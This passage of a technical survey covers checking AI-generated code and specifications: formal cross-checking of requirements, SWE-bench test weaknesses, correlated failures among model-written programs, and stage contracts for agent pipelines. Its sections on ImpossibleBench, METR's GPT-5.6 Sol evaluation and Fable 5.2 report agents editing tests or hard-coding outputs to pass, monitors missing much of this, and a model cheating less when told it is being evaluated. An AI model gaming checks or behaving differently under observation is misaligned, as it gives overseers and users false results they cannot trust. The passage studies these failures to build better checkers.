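| The requirements contradict each other | An email must have seven sentences and also fewer than seven | An input for which no output is acceptable |
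| The request leaves an output open | A price comes to 4.5 cents, and no rule covers half a cent | Two acceptable outputs for one input |
| The properties are too weak | A sorting program only has to return a list in order, so it may return an empty one | An altered program that still passes |
| A rule depends on a component that nobody checked | An agent asks before giving a refund only because its model chooses to | A model output that breaks the rule |
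| A tool, or its description of the artifact, is wrong | A formal translation of a program rounds differently from the program | Two tools that disagree, or a run that contradicts the translation |

The sorting example comes from *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Weak properties are easy to overlook because correct programs satisfy them too. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a tool that found ten specification bugs in six verified systems written in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Each bug allowed an incorrect program to pass.

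A specification can also be missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes Dafny programs for short coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so the proofs showed little more than that the programs were well formed and would finish. The example in the method's prompt also had no postcondition, so the result does not show what the model would write if asked for one. In a second system, which requires every program to refer to a separate specification, 11.5% of verified programs still failed hidden tests on one set of tasks, and 14.8% failed on another.

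When checking an agent, FCP treats the model as an unknown component that could output anything. Shashank tested this on an online store's returns assistant that had nine checkable rules. With a scaffold that carried out whatever the model proposed, compliance with all nine rules depended on the model, and the solver found that the assistant could issue a $406 refund in its first turn. A scaffold with 91 lines of gates enforced eight of the rules for every possible model output, and the ninth contradicted another rule.

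Ordinary trial runs would have revealed little of this. In 18 conversations with three models, the gates never had to block a proposal. Shashank also planted eight bugs in the gates, six of which have no effect as long as the model follows the rules.

### Two readings of one request

FCP works in four steps:

1. A model splits the request into single requirements, quotes the text behind each one and flags ambiguous phrases.
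2. Two models, the *formalizers*, each write a reading of every requirement. They see neither the artifact nor each other's work.
3. An ordinary program uses solvers to look for inputs on which the readings disagree, inputs for which no output satisfies all the requirements, and inputs for which several outputs do. It doesn't need an artifact for this, so it can examine a request before anyone writes code.
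4. Once an artifact exists, the program checks it against both readings and repeats every failure on the artifact itself.

When the artifact is code, FCP runs it on many inputs. These include every number that appears in the request, the readings or the code, and the numbers next to it, because mistakes often occur at such boundaries. If FCP can translate the code into logic, a solver also tries to prove each result for all inputs.

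FCP certifies a requirement only if the code passes under both readings, the readings are equivalent, the requirement is not part of a contradiction, and its text contains no flagged phrase. It sends all other requirements to the author.

FCP compares readings in the context of the other requirements, because readings often differ only in situations that another requirement rules out. In the checkout task below, the price rules covered only calls that return a price in two readings, and every call in a third. All three readings were equivalent given the other requirements.

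### A checkout with contradictory rules

The checkout function takes a subtotal, a coupon and whether the customer is a member. Two of its seven rules are that shipping is free from $50 and that adding items must never lower the amount charged. Shipping on smaller orders costs $4.99. Without discounts, the rules give:

- for a subtotal of $49.99: $49.99 + $4.99 = $54.98
- for a subtotal of $50.00: $50.00 + $0 = $50.00

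A customer who adds one cent's worth of goods pays $4.98 less, so no program can follow both rules. FCP looks for such conflicts by trying pairs of neighbouring boundary values and using a solver to check whether any outputs would satisfy every requirement. It found this pair in 17 to 65 seconds, depending on the interpretation, before any code existed.

Shashank gave the same request to three Claude models. All three mentioned the conflict in their replies, wrote a program and tests, and resolved the conflict in different ways:

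| Model | Own tests passed | What the program does | Rule it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 134 | Charges $4.98 for shipping at $50.00, so the total stays at $54.98 | Free shipping from $50 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 196, plus one test marked as an expected failure | Lets the total fall to $50.00 | Adding items never lowers the charge |
| Opus 5.5 | 745 | Charges only 2 cents for shipping at $49.98, so the total is $50.00 | Full shipping charge below $50 |

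Each test suite encodes its author's decision. Some of the models' programs failed other models' tests, in one case 212 of 745.

FCP returned three questions to the author: which rule to relax at $50, whether the $50 refers to the price before or after discounts, and how to round half a cent. Until the author answers, FCP certifies 9 of 27 requirement-program pairs. If the author decides that the total may fall at $50, FCP certifies Sonnet's program on all the other requirements and reports the shipping charges in the other two programs as faults.

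FCP can also search for contradictions in instructions for prose. One request asked for a product email with a greeting and three features, each followed by a benefit, in a body of "under 7 sentences". Counting the greeting, that makes seven sentences, one over the limit. An Opus judge passed all three models' emails on every instruction and labeled the request satisfiable, because it did not count the greeting. That interpretation is reasonable, but the judge's output did not identify it as an interpretation.

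### Results on hardware and code

The hardware study covers four small designs, including a queue and an arbiter that decides which device may act next. Shashank planted 13 defects in their written specifications and 28 in the designs. The study scores the results against a reference reading of each specification, which FCP is not given. Of 98 model-written readings, 44 (45%) were equivalent to the reference. The others mostly differed in timing, in conditions or in how they resolved contradictions.

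The table compares possible rules for accepting a requirement without review:

| Rule for accepting a requirement | Accepted on correct designs | Violations accepted on faulty designs |
|---|---|---|
| One model's reading is proved | 92 of 104 | 56 of 244 |
| All readings are proved, with no comparison | 77 of 104 | 10 of 244 |
| Readings are equivalent given a few other requirements, which are proved | 64 of 104 | 5 of 244 |
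| Readings are equivalent given all other requirements, which are proved under both readings | 31 of 104 | 0 of 244 |
| Readings are equivalent on their own | 7 of 104 | 0 of 244 |

Trusting the model-written assertions would have falsely certified 56 of the 244 violated requirements (23%), while FCP certified none. However, FCP sends more than two thirds of the requirements on correct designs to a person. The increase from 7 to 31 accepted requirements comes entirely from one of the four designs. The 244 violations are not a random sample, and 30 of the 56 false certificates come from one formalizer's assertions for the queue.

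In all 45 cases where the formalizers disagreed, at least one of them was wrong. This is almost true by definition, because two different readings cannot both match the reference. The result confirms that the comparison works and that its alarms are worth investigating, but it does not show how many errors the comparison misses. When the formalizers agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice.

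In the code study, three models each wrote programs for ten tasks, and Shashank planted one contradiction in each task. The programs violated 33 requirements in total. Every program passed its own tests, so trusting the tests would have certified all 33 violations, whereas FCP certified three. In nine of the ten tasks, all three models resolved the contradiction the same way, so comparing their programs would not have revealed it.

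The figure of 33 out of 33 is weak evidence about ordinary requests. When rules contradict each other, every program has to break at least one, and a model that picks which rule to break will write tests that fit its choice. The models' summaries named the contradiction in 25 of 30 cases, so the models disclosed the problem more often than their test results suggest. FCP found nine of the ten contradictions from the formalizers' readings, a similar rate, but it also supplied inputs that prove each contradiction it found.

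The tasks were few, and most asked for a single function or class. All the models came from one company. Real requests are longer, and their defects may be harder to find than planted ones.

### The gift card, where everyone agreed

All three of FCP's false certificates in the code study came from a gift card program. A card can hold at most $500, and loading $100 or more earns a $5 bonus. The program must reject "a load that would take it over" the limit, but the request is ambiguous about whether the bonus counts as part of the load.

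Suppose a customer loads $495.01 onto an empty card. Under a literal reading of the rule, the load stays under the limit, so the program must accept it. The bonus then brings the balance to $500.01, which breaks the limit, so the rules contradict each other. Both formalizers and all three programs counted the bonus and rejected the load. Counting the bonus removes the contradiction but means refusing a load that the literal rule allows.

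The model that split up the request had flagged the phrase, so FCP did not certify the requirement about the limit. However, the phrase's meaning also affects the requirement about loading money, which had no flag, and FCP certified that requirement for all three programs. A solver even proved the programs correct for every input under both formalizers' readings, but a proof of conformance does not correct a shared misreading.

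Whether the models were wrong is debatable. Many shop owners would probably want the bonus to count, and Shashank chose the literal reading as the reference. But the request is ambiguous, so FCP should have asked for clarification.

To fix this, Shashank added another formalizer, told to adopt the interpretation that nobody had chosen. If this changes the reading of a requirement, that requirement goes to the author. Across the ten tasks, the fix took 20 more formalizers and cost $25. It removed the three false certificates but also withheld 12 of 87 correct ones. Later versions of the rule withheld only three correct certificates, but they came after Shashank had seen the results. The fix itself was also a response to this failure, so it still needs a test on new tasks.

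The repair also works only for phrases that a model has flagged. The EquiVM agents had a different source of shared error, because they derived their specifications from the contracts' own code.

### Independent versions that fail together

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether people who work separately make different mistakes. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote, assuming that different versions would rarely fail on the same input. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and each version went through a million random tests.

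Let pᵢ be the share of tests that version i fails. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on a given test is

1 − P₀ − P₁,

where P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇) is the chance that none fails, and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. The measured failure rates imply about 126 such tests in a million. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255.

Six of the programs never failed, and the rest gave the right answer on more than 99% of tests. But about half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, when testing whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer checked for an angle of 0 degrees at the chosen point but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the shared faults, so a clear request would not have prevented them.

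In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected under independence. The programs had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but many calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same tests.

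Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program caused more than half of all individual failures, and voting mainly removed outliers like it. The worst groups still failed on 419 tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%.

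FCP avoids part of this problem because it uses disagreement to find questions rather than letting a majority decide the answer. But it still treats agreement as a reason to certify, and both formalizers in each study were copies of the same model. Using models from different companies would probably reduce shared misreadings, though these experiments measured errors in programs, not in formal readings.

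Comparing formal specifications is also older than language models. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two people or teams independently wrote formal specifications, which were checked against each other mathematically before programming began.

### What the author has to do

FCP leaves a lot of work for the author. On the correct hardware designs, each reading produced 8 to 27 decisions to review, partly because the models flagged 73% to 95% of the hardware requirements as ambiguous. They caught every planted defect this way, but most of the flags were unnecessary.

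The share of combinations of a requirement and a program that FCP certified varied widely between coding tasks:

| Task | Certified |
|---|---|
| Gift card, after the repair | 18 of 24 |
| Student pricing | 12 of 18 |
| Card number masking | 9 of 21 |
| Checkout | 9 of 27 |
| Payment retry | 9 of 27 |
| Invoice lines | 6 of 24 |
| Saving a file safely | 6 of 24 |
| Rate limiter | None |

An automated version of FCP reviewed Opus's gift card program and certified seven requirements, but asked 24 questions. The author has to answer each question only once, however many programs FCP checks against the request. Shashank counted decisions but did not measure how long they took, so it is unknown whether answering the questions is faster than reviewing the code.

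On short problems, simply asking a model worked better than FCP. Shashank took 20 coding problems from a public collection, each with its original description and three versions altered to be ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. FCP managed to review 53 of the 60 altered versions and raised a solver-backed question on 34 of them. The same model without tools, told to ask before coding, asked a question on about 56 of the 60. It also asked about only 1 of 20 original descriptions, while FCP asked about 3 of 19. FCP's advantage is that it backs its questions with concrete evidence, which may matter more for long requests.

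### How often models translate prose correctly

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, had models turn programming-contest problems into formal specifications, and tested the specifications on valid and invalid inputs and outputs. They illustrate the possible errors with a program that must return the first position of a number in a sorted list, or −1 if the number is missing. A faulty specification might:

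- forbid repeated numbers, and so reject valid inputs
- forget to require that the list is sorted
- reject −1 as an answer
- accept any position of the number instead of only the first

A verifier can certify a faulty program if the specification accepts the wrong position, and it will reject a correct program if the specification rejects −1.

The table compares these results with other measurements. The tasks and scoring differ, so the rates do not rank the models.

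| Source | Translation | Model | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 581 contest problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| | | Other frontier models | 51.1–57.8% |
| | | Open models | 21.5–25.5% |
| Shashank | 98 readings of hardware requirements | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 45% |
| Dantas and colleagues | Planning problems, from one study in their review | Several | 24.8–34.2% |
| *Beyond Compilation* | 227 university mathematics statements | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% each, according to a model judge |

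The mathematics result probably understates what the newest models can do. A closer review, also by models, classified only 4 of the judge's 54 rejections as real translation errors. The others were due to mistakes by the judge, an older model, or to textbook statements that were faulty or unclear. However, nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. The hardware result shows that recent models can still do badly when the text is long, concerns timing and contains deliberate contradictions.

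Requirements with several conditions are another weak point. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports perfect or nearly perfect results on 11 of 15 requirements, but recommends that a person check complex "if … then" statements. Models specialized in code did worse than general-purpose ones when *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) tested 30 models on TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems.

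One way to check a specification with fewer resources than FCP is to translate it back into English. In Amster and colleagues' proposed method, one model describes the formal statement without seeing the request, and another compares the description with the request. One specification was supposed to remove the front element of a list, but the description showed that it removed the last. The method's accuracy, averaged over faithful and faulty translations, was 88% to 93% across four formal languages, compared with 80% to 84% for a model that saw the request and the formal statement together. Most of the faulty examples were made by deliberately changing correct ones, and real misreadings may be less obvious. Agarwal and colleagues found that a plain model judge missed 26% of the faults that their tests caught.

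As translations improve, more of a judge's rejections become false alarms. Suppose that a share e of the translations is wrong, and let α and β again stand for the rates of missed faults and false alarms. The share of the judge's rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − α) / [e(1 − α) + (1 − e)β].

With α = β = 0.1, 79% of the rejected translations are actually wrong if 30% of all translations are wrong, but only 8% are if the overall error rate is 1%. At the 1% rate, a person would have to read about twelve rejected translations to find one real mistake.

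## SWE-bench: test suites as the checker of AI-written code

Few software projects have a formal specification, so most coding agents rely on tests to check their work. The best evidence on how often tests are wrong comes from SWE-bench, a public collection of 2,294 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Many agents have attempted the same issues, so researchers can recheck thousands of patches that passed.

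Each task comes from an issue that the project's developers have already fixed. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that decide the result:

- tests that fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix
- tests that pass both before and after the developers' fix, and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else

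A patch must pass every test, and the agent doesn't see the tests. They come from the developers' own pull request, a proposed change to the project's code. The developers wanted to confirm that one fix worked, not to judge every patch someone else might write, so the tests pass some faulty patches and fail some correct ones.

Most audits use SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that OpenAI published in 2024. To create it, software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

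### Wrong patches that pass

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) rechecked patches from three agents in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed in their pull request, so they first ran each project's full test suite. They then had a language model write tests that give different results for the agent's patch and the developers' patch. They obtained such tests for 29.6% of the patches.

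A difference is not always a mistake, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was meant to fix a mathematics library that, in one mode, rejected valid points because it wrongly classified their coordinates as imaginary. The patch switched off the check in that mode, so the library also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

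In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model write additional tests and reviewed each disagreement themselves. They also found a fault in the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. For example, it could not handle a test whose output ran over two lines. The program had recorded tests incorrectly for 271 of the 500 tasks, and correcting it exposed 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench had marked as passed. IronFleet's build program similarly misread a verifier's output.

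*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively for weak tests. A model first wrote tests for the lines of code that a fix affects. It then wrote plausible but faulty patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. One issue required changing how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that fail when the password is a number.

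The table shows how many of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified turned out to be wrong:

| Audit | Patches rechecked | Method | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | All of the projects' own tests | 68 (7.8%) |
| | The same 877 | Comparison with the developers' patches, with a sample checked by hand | About 11% (estimate) |
| UTBoost | 584, for the 26 tasks whose tests proved too weak | Additional tests | 92 (16%) |
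| SWE-ABS | 11,041, from the 30 highest-ranked agents | Tests designed to catch plausible faulty patches | 2,184 (20%) |

The 11% estimate counts only patches that were certainly wrong, so the true figure could be higher. The SWE-ABS figure of 20% depends on the new tests being fair. A manual inspection found that the new tests for 53 tasks required details of the developers' own patch, and the team corrected these tests before calculating the figure. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15% of the total.

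Making the tests run more of the code improved them only slightly, as Csmith had already shown for GCC. The initial model-written tests exposed at least one wrong patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that had not yet run raised this to 198, and adding tests based on faulty patches raised it to 251.

These results give a rough value for α in the retry formula, the rate at which a checker misses faults. The highest-ranked agent solved 394 of the 500 tasks according to the original tests, but only 311 according to the new ones. If every patch that failed either set of tests was wrong, the agent wrote 189 wrong patches and 83 of them passed the original tests, so α is about 0.44. By that formula, about 79% of the patches that a scaffold accepted because they passed the original tests would be correct.

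A pipeline can't use SWE-ABS's stronger tests on a new issue, because SWE-ABS starts from a correct patch and nobody has written one yet.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious problems in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests used a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentioned, so a working patch without a function of that name would fail.
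- In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. In one case, the developers had fixed three issues in a single pull request. The agent received the description of only one, but the tests covered all three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found problems in 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500, and some of the 362 tasks it did not audit may have problems too.

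A smaller check found fewer false alarms. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, asked developers who maintain three of the projects whether they would accept each of 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. The maintainers might have turned down a working patch because of its style, so this check may have missed some false alarms.

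Unfair tests also reward models that were trained on the answers. SWE-bench's issues and fixes are public, and OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these tasks, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

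OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. It later withdrew that recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks for closer review. Engineers judged 249 of them broken, while AI agents and a researcher counted 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The tests are too weak in some of these tasks and too strict in others.

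### Agents that work towards the tests

GCC's optimizer makes mistakes, but it does not adjust its output to get past Necula's validator. A coding agent may adjust its output to pass tests. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and many scaffolds report failed tests to the agent so that it can try again. The agent may then find a way to pass without doing the task. α therefore depends on the agent as well as the test suite. Tests that catch most ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer faulty patches from an agent that is trying to pass them.

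SWE-bench hides its tests, so agents can't easily tailor their patches to them. In many real projects, agents can read and edit the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured what agents do with this access. It used 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, with the tests altered to contradict the task. If a function should return 4 for some input, one version of the tests expected 5, and another expected both 4 and 5.

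Zhong and colleagues instructed agents to follow the task description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was flawed. No patch could satisfy both the description and the tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating. Agents passed by changing the tests or by writing code that produced the expected results without following the description.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong expected value. On the tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%, and o3 on 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the shorter LiveCodeBench problems, where GPT-5 cheated on 2.9% of those with one wrong expected value.

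These rates come from tasks with no honest way to pass, so they do not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. Some passes may also have come from misunderstandings. One agent followed a wrong test and said that it was keeping the software compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or a misreading of the task.

They also tested ways to reduce cheating, and measured the effect of each on the original, solvable tasks. All but the first row below concern SWE-bench tasks:

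| Change | Cheating | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions (LiveCodeBench, contradictory tests) | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12%; much less effect on Opus 4.1 | Slightly worse |
| Hidden tests | Almost none | Worse |
| Tests the agent can read but not edit | Reduced, especially for Opus 4.1 | Better than with hidden tests |
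| One submission instead of several | 38% to 33%, averaged over all models | 83% to 80% |

Clearer instructions are easy to add, but they made less difference on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the contradictory tasks with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones. The option to stop was more effective for OpenAI's models. It gives the agent an acceptable way to end the run, whereas a scaffold that repeatedly prompts for another attempt adds pressure to pass.

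Read-only tests resemble Trivet's rule against changing a theorem, but they provide less protection because an agent that can read the tests can write code that works only for the tested inputs.

A second model can look for cheating, but it misses many cases. Two Claude models reviewing transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

The behaviour has continued in newer models. In an evaluation by METR, the 2026 model GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR wanted to estimate how long a software task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating. The higher figure counts those runs as successes,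 according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and METR did not consider any of the estimates robust. Unlike ImpossibleBench, this evaluation was not designed to make honest success impossible, so agents also cheat on tasks they could, at least in principle, do properly.

### What maintainers require beyond passing tests

A patch can pass fair tests without gaming them and still be one that a project would reject. In METR's study, four maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models from 2024 and 2025, without being told who had written them. Of these, 265 had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge about half of the passing patches into the project.

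This conclusion accounts for the maintainers' own inconsistency. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Their reasons for rejecting AI patches ranged from poor style to breaking other code or failing to fix the issue. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers can usually revise their work after feedback, so some of the rejected patches might have needed only small changes.

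FrontierCode is a benchmark that tries to measure whether maintainers would merge a patch. It comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, explain that maintainers write the tasks and decide what a patch must satisfy. Some criteria are blockers, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, affect the score of patches that pass all the blockers. The checks include:

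- **Tests of the patch.** On complex tasks, a model can adapt the tests to the names the agent chose. This would avoid false alarms like the one over `get_annotation`.
- **Tests of the agent's tests.** These must fail on the old code, or they would not detect the original problem.
- **Limits on the change.** A program checks which files the agent changed and how many lines it added.
- **Model judgement.** A model compares the code with written criteria for quality.

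One task asked for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so an ordinary test would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings somewhere else, only the first line of each of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had classed this flaw as one that must be fixed before the code could be merged.

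Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on requirements that an agent should work out for itself. For example, if an issue describes a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score at launch, 45.5%, which is not the share of its patches that maintainers would merge. Since a patch that fails a blocker scores zero and no patch can score above 100%, at least 45.5% of the model's patches must have passed every blocker.

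Cognition also found problems in code that human developers had merged. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the project's original solution, often because reviewers had noticed subtle cases that the original handled badly. One original solution contained a security vulnerability. The SWE-bench audits used the developers' patches as their standard of correctness, so they could have missed faults that an agent's patch shared with the developers' patch.

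Lu and colleagues had no plans to publish FrontierCode's tasks, because models might then train on them. Keeping the tasks private helps prevent the contamination that affected SWE-bench, but outside researchers can't audit FrontierCode's tests and criteria in the same way.

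## What the cases share, and what a checked agent pipeline needs

Every checker described so far compares an artifact with a reference, such as a theorem, a plan, a set of tests or an earlier version of a program. The table summarizes the main cases.

| Case | Artifact | Who wrote the specification | Checker | Evidence from a pass | Cost | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necula's validator | Program after each GCC pass | Nobody; the program before the pass serves | Branch matching and equation solving | Equivalence for all inputs | About four times the pass's own running time | Unknown; it flagged the two known bugs tried |
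| Alive2 | LLVM function after a pass | Nobody; the function before the pass serves | SMT solver | Proof up to a limit on loops | 2.5 hours for 36,000 test functions | 7 of 36 known bugs |
| CompCert | The compiler | Leroy and later developers | Coq | Proof for every source program | Six person-years by 2018 | Bugs in unproved parts and processor models |
| seL4 | Machine code of the kernel | The seL4 team, for its earlier proof | Two SMT solvers | Proof for each function | About an hour at level O1 | No known bug; assembly code stayed unchecked |
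| EquiVM | Bytecode of a contract | A script and an agent, from the source code | Lean | Proof for every call | 6 to 35 hours of agent time per proof | Gas costs, log entries, mistakes in the source |
| Spec Kit Agents | Specification, plan, tasks, code | The agent, from a feature request | A model with search tools and tests | Judgement and test results | About 13 extra minutes per feature | Not measured |
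| VReAct | Single results and final answer | The agent, in its plan | Gates, then a judge | Right form, and a source for the result | One model call per judgement, none for gates | A man's name where the next step needed a region |
| ARTIC | Translated procedure | Experts in prose, then a model | Type checks, a judge, dry runs | Agreement on invented cases | Under $3 per procedure with a cheap model | Probably an error in the warehouse procedure |
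| FCP | Code for a request | Two models, from the request | Solvers and test runs | Conformance under both readings | Many questions for the author | 3 of 33 violations, from one shared misreading |
| SWE-bench | Patch | Developers, for their own fix | Test suite | Correct results on tested inputs | Little, because the tests existed | Up to 20% of accepted patches were wrong |

The cases report resource use in different units. Only Alive2, FCP and SWE-bench have a large enough count of missed faults to be useful. Nobody has measured how many wrong plans pass the checks in the agent pipelines that check prose.

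### Formal inputs, fixed stages and responsive producers

Checking a GCC or LLVM pass requires no separate specification, because the program before the pass is the specification for the program after it. A request written in prose must first be turned into a formal specification, and any mistakes in that specification carry over into every later check. Dantas and colleagues found no approach among their 38 studies that was sound, complete and scalable, captured the meaning of a request, and left the agent useful.

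Pipelines also differ in whether the stages stay the same from run to run. A compiler runs the same passes every time, so its developers can spend months on a checker and use it for years. *UCAgent* (Wang, Yao et al., 2026) describes an agent that also works this way. It tests chip designs in 31 fixed stages, each with its own automatic checker, and cannot start a stage until the previous one has passed. The team arrived at 31 by splitting the stages whose checkers kept triggering retries. VReAct's agent creates new subtasks for every question, so its checkers have to be generic. They can test whether a result is a person, but not whether it is the right kind of person for the question.

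Menzo and colleagues recommend that physics researchers turn the established parts of a workflow into fixed, tested operations and let agents write free-form code only where the methods are still changing. A reviewer would then mainly have to check that the agent chose suitable operations and combined them correctly.

Producers also differ, since a coding agent, unlike GCC, may adapt to its checker, and newer models may also behave differently when told about a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment designed to tempt it. The rate fell to 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The study took a few days and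 compared the models in one environment. If the result holds more widely, a developer can't assume that error rates from an announced evaluation will apply to ordinary work.

### A contract for one stage

A *contract* is a specification for a stage that also covers what the stage may rely on. The failures in the earlier cases suggest six entries:

- the inputs, meaning every artifact that the stage may read
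- the assumptions about those inputs
- the promised properties of the output
- the details that the output must preserve from the input
- the evidence that a checker needs before it accepts the output
- the action that the scaffold takes after a rejection

A stage takes an input x and produces an output y. Its contract consists of assumptions A(x), promised properties G(x, y), and a set P of details to preserve. The stage meets its contract if, whenever A(x) is true, G(x, y) is true and y agrees with x on everything in P. Two stages fit together if the first stage's promises and preserved details imply the second stage's assumptions. The unsorted table in the web shop example breaks this condition.

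Details that must be preserved need their own entry because models make changes nobody asked for. Wang, Yao and colleagues had a model turn a chip specification into a list of features and then into a plan for measuring test coverage. Although they prompted it to keep the original terms, the model changed "overrun" to "overflow" and added an "underrun" scenario that did not belong in the design. UCAgent now makes the model attach labels to each feature and repeat them in the coverage plan and the tests. A gate rejects an artifact if a label is missing or does not match. A matching label shows which feature a test is meant to cover, but the test could still be useless.

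The evidence entry should name the checks that have to run. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (Rossiello and Subramanian, 2026) describes a pipeline that writes data-analysis code and attaches a validation report. The paper's example report has the status "VALIDATED" even though its runtime check entry is "false". The pipeline runs the code only when sample data is available, so the next stage could treat code that passed only syntax and data-format checks as code that ran successfully.

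The table applies the contract to the four stages of the bug-report agent. The last row lists questions that no gate can decide.

| | Requirement | Plan | Patch | Test report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Bug report, current code | Requirement, current code | Requirement, plan, current code | Log from the test runner |
| Assumptions | The report concerns the current version | The user has settled any ambiguity; dates are in the shop's local time | The merged table is sorted by order number | The log belongs to this version of the patch |
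| Promised properties | The export has exactly one row for each order in the date range | Each requirement has a planned change; a step sorts the merged table by order number | The code satisfies the requirement and follows the plan | The report lists every test that ran and its result |
| Preserved details | The user's words, quoted beside the requirement | Date range, time zone, one row per order | Order amounts, other features, existing test files | Exact numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests |
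| Required evidence | An order table on which the current code lists an order twice | Matching labels for each requirement; a search that finds the named functions | The example table now gives one row per order; hidden tests pass; a solver finds no duplicates in tables of up to eight rows | Totals that match the log; a deliberately failing test that appears as a failure |
| Action on rejection | Restate it, or ask the user if two readings differ | Write a new plan, then return to the requirement after two rejections | Return the failing table to the agent; after three attempts, return to the plan | Generate the report again from the log |
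| No gate can decide | Whether the user wanted refunds on separate rows | Whether the planned change is a sensible way to fix the bug | Whether the shop's developers would want to maintain this code | Whether the tests cover what the user cares about |

Filling in the table also shows where a pipeline doesn't need a model. An ordinary program can turn a test log into a list of results, so the agent doesn't need to write the test report. The plan also sorts the final export by date, which is not in the requirement, so the contract for the plan should mark that choice as optional. A patch that sorts by customer name could then pass.

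### Published proposals for agent contracts

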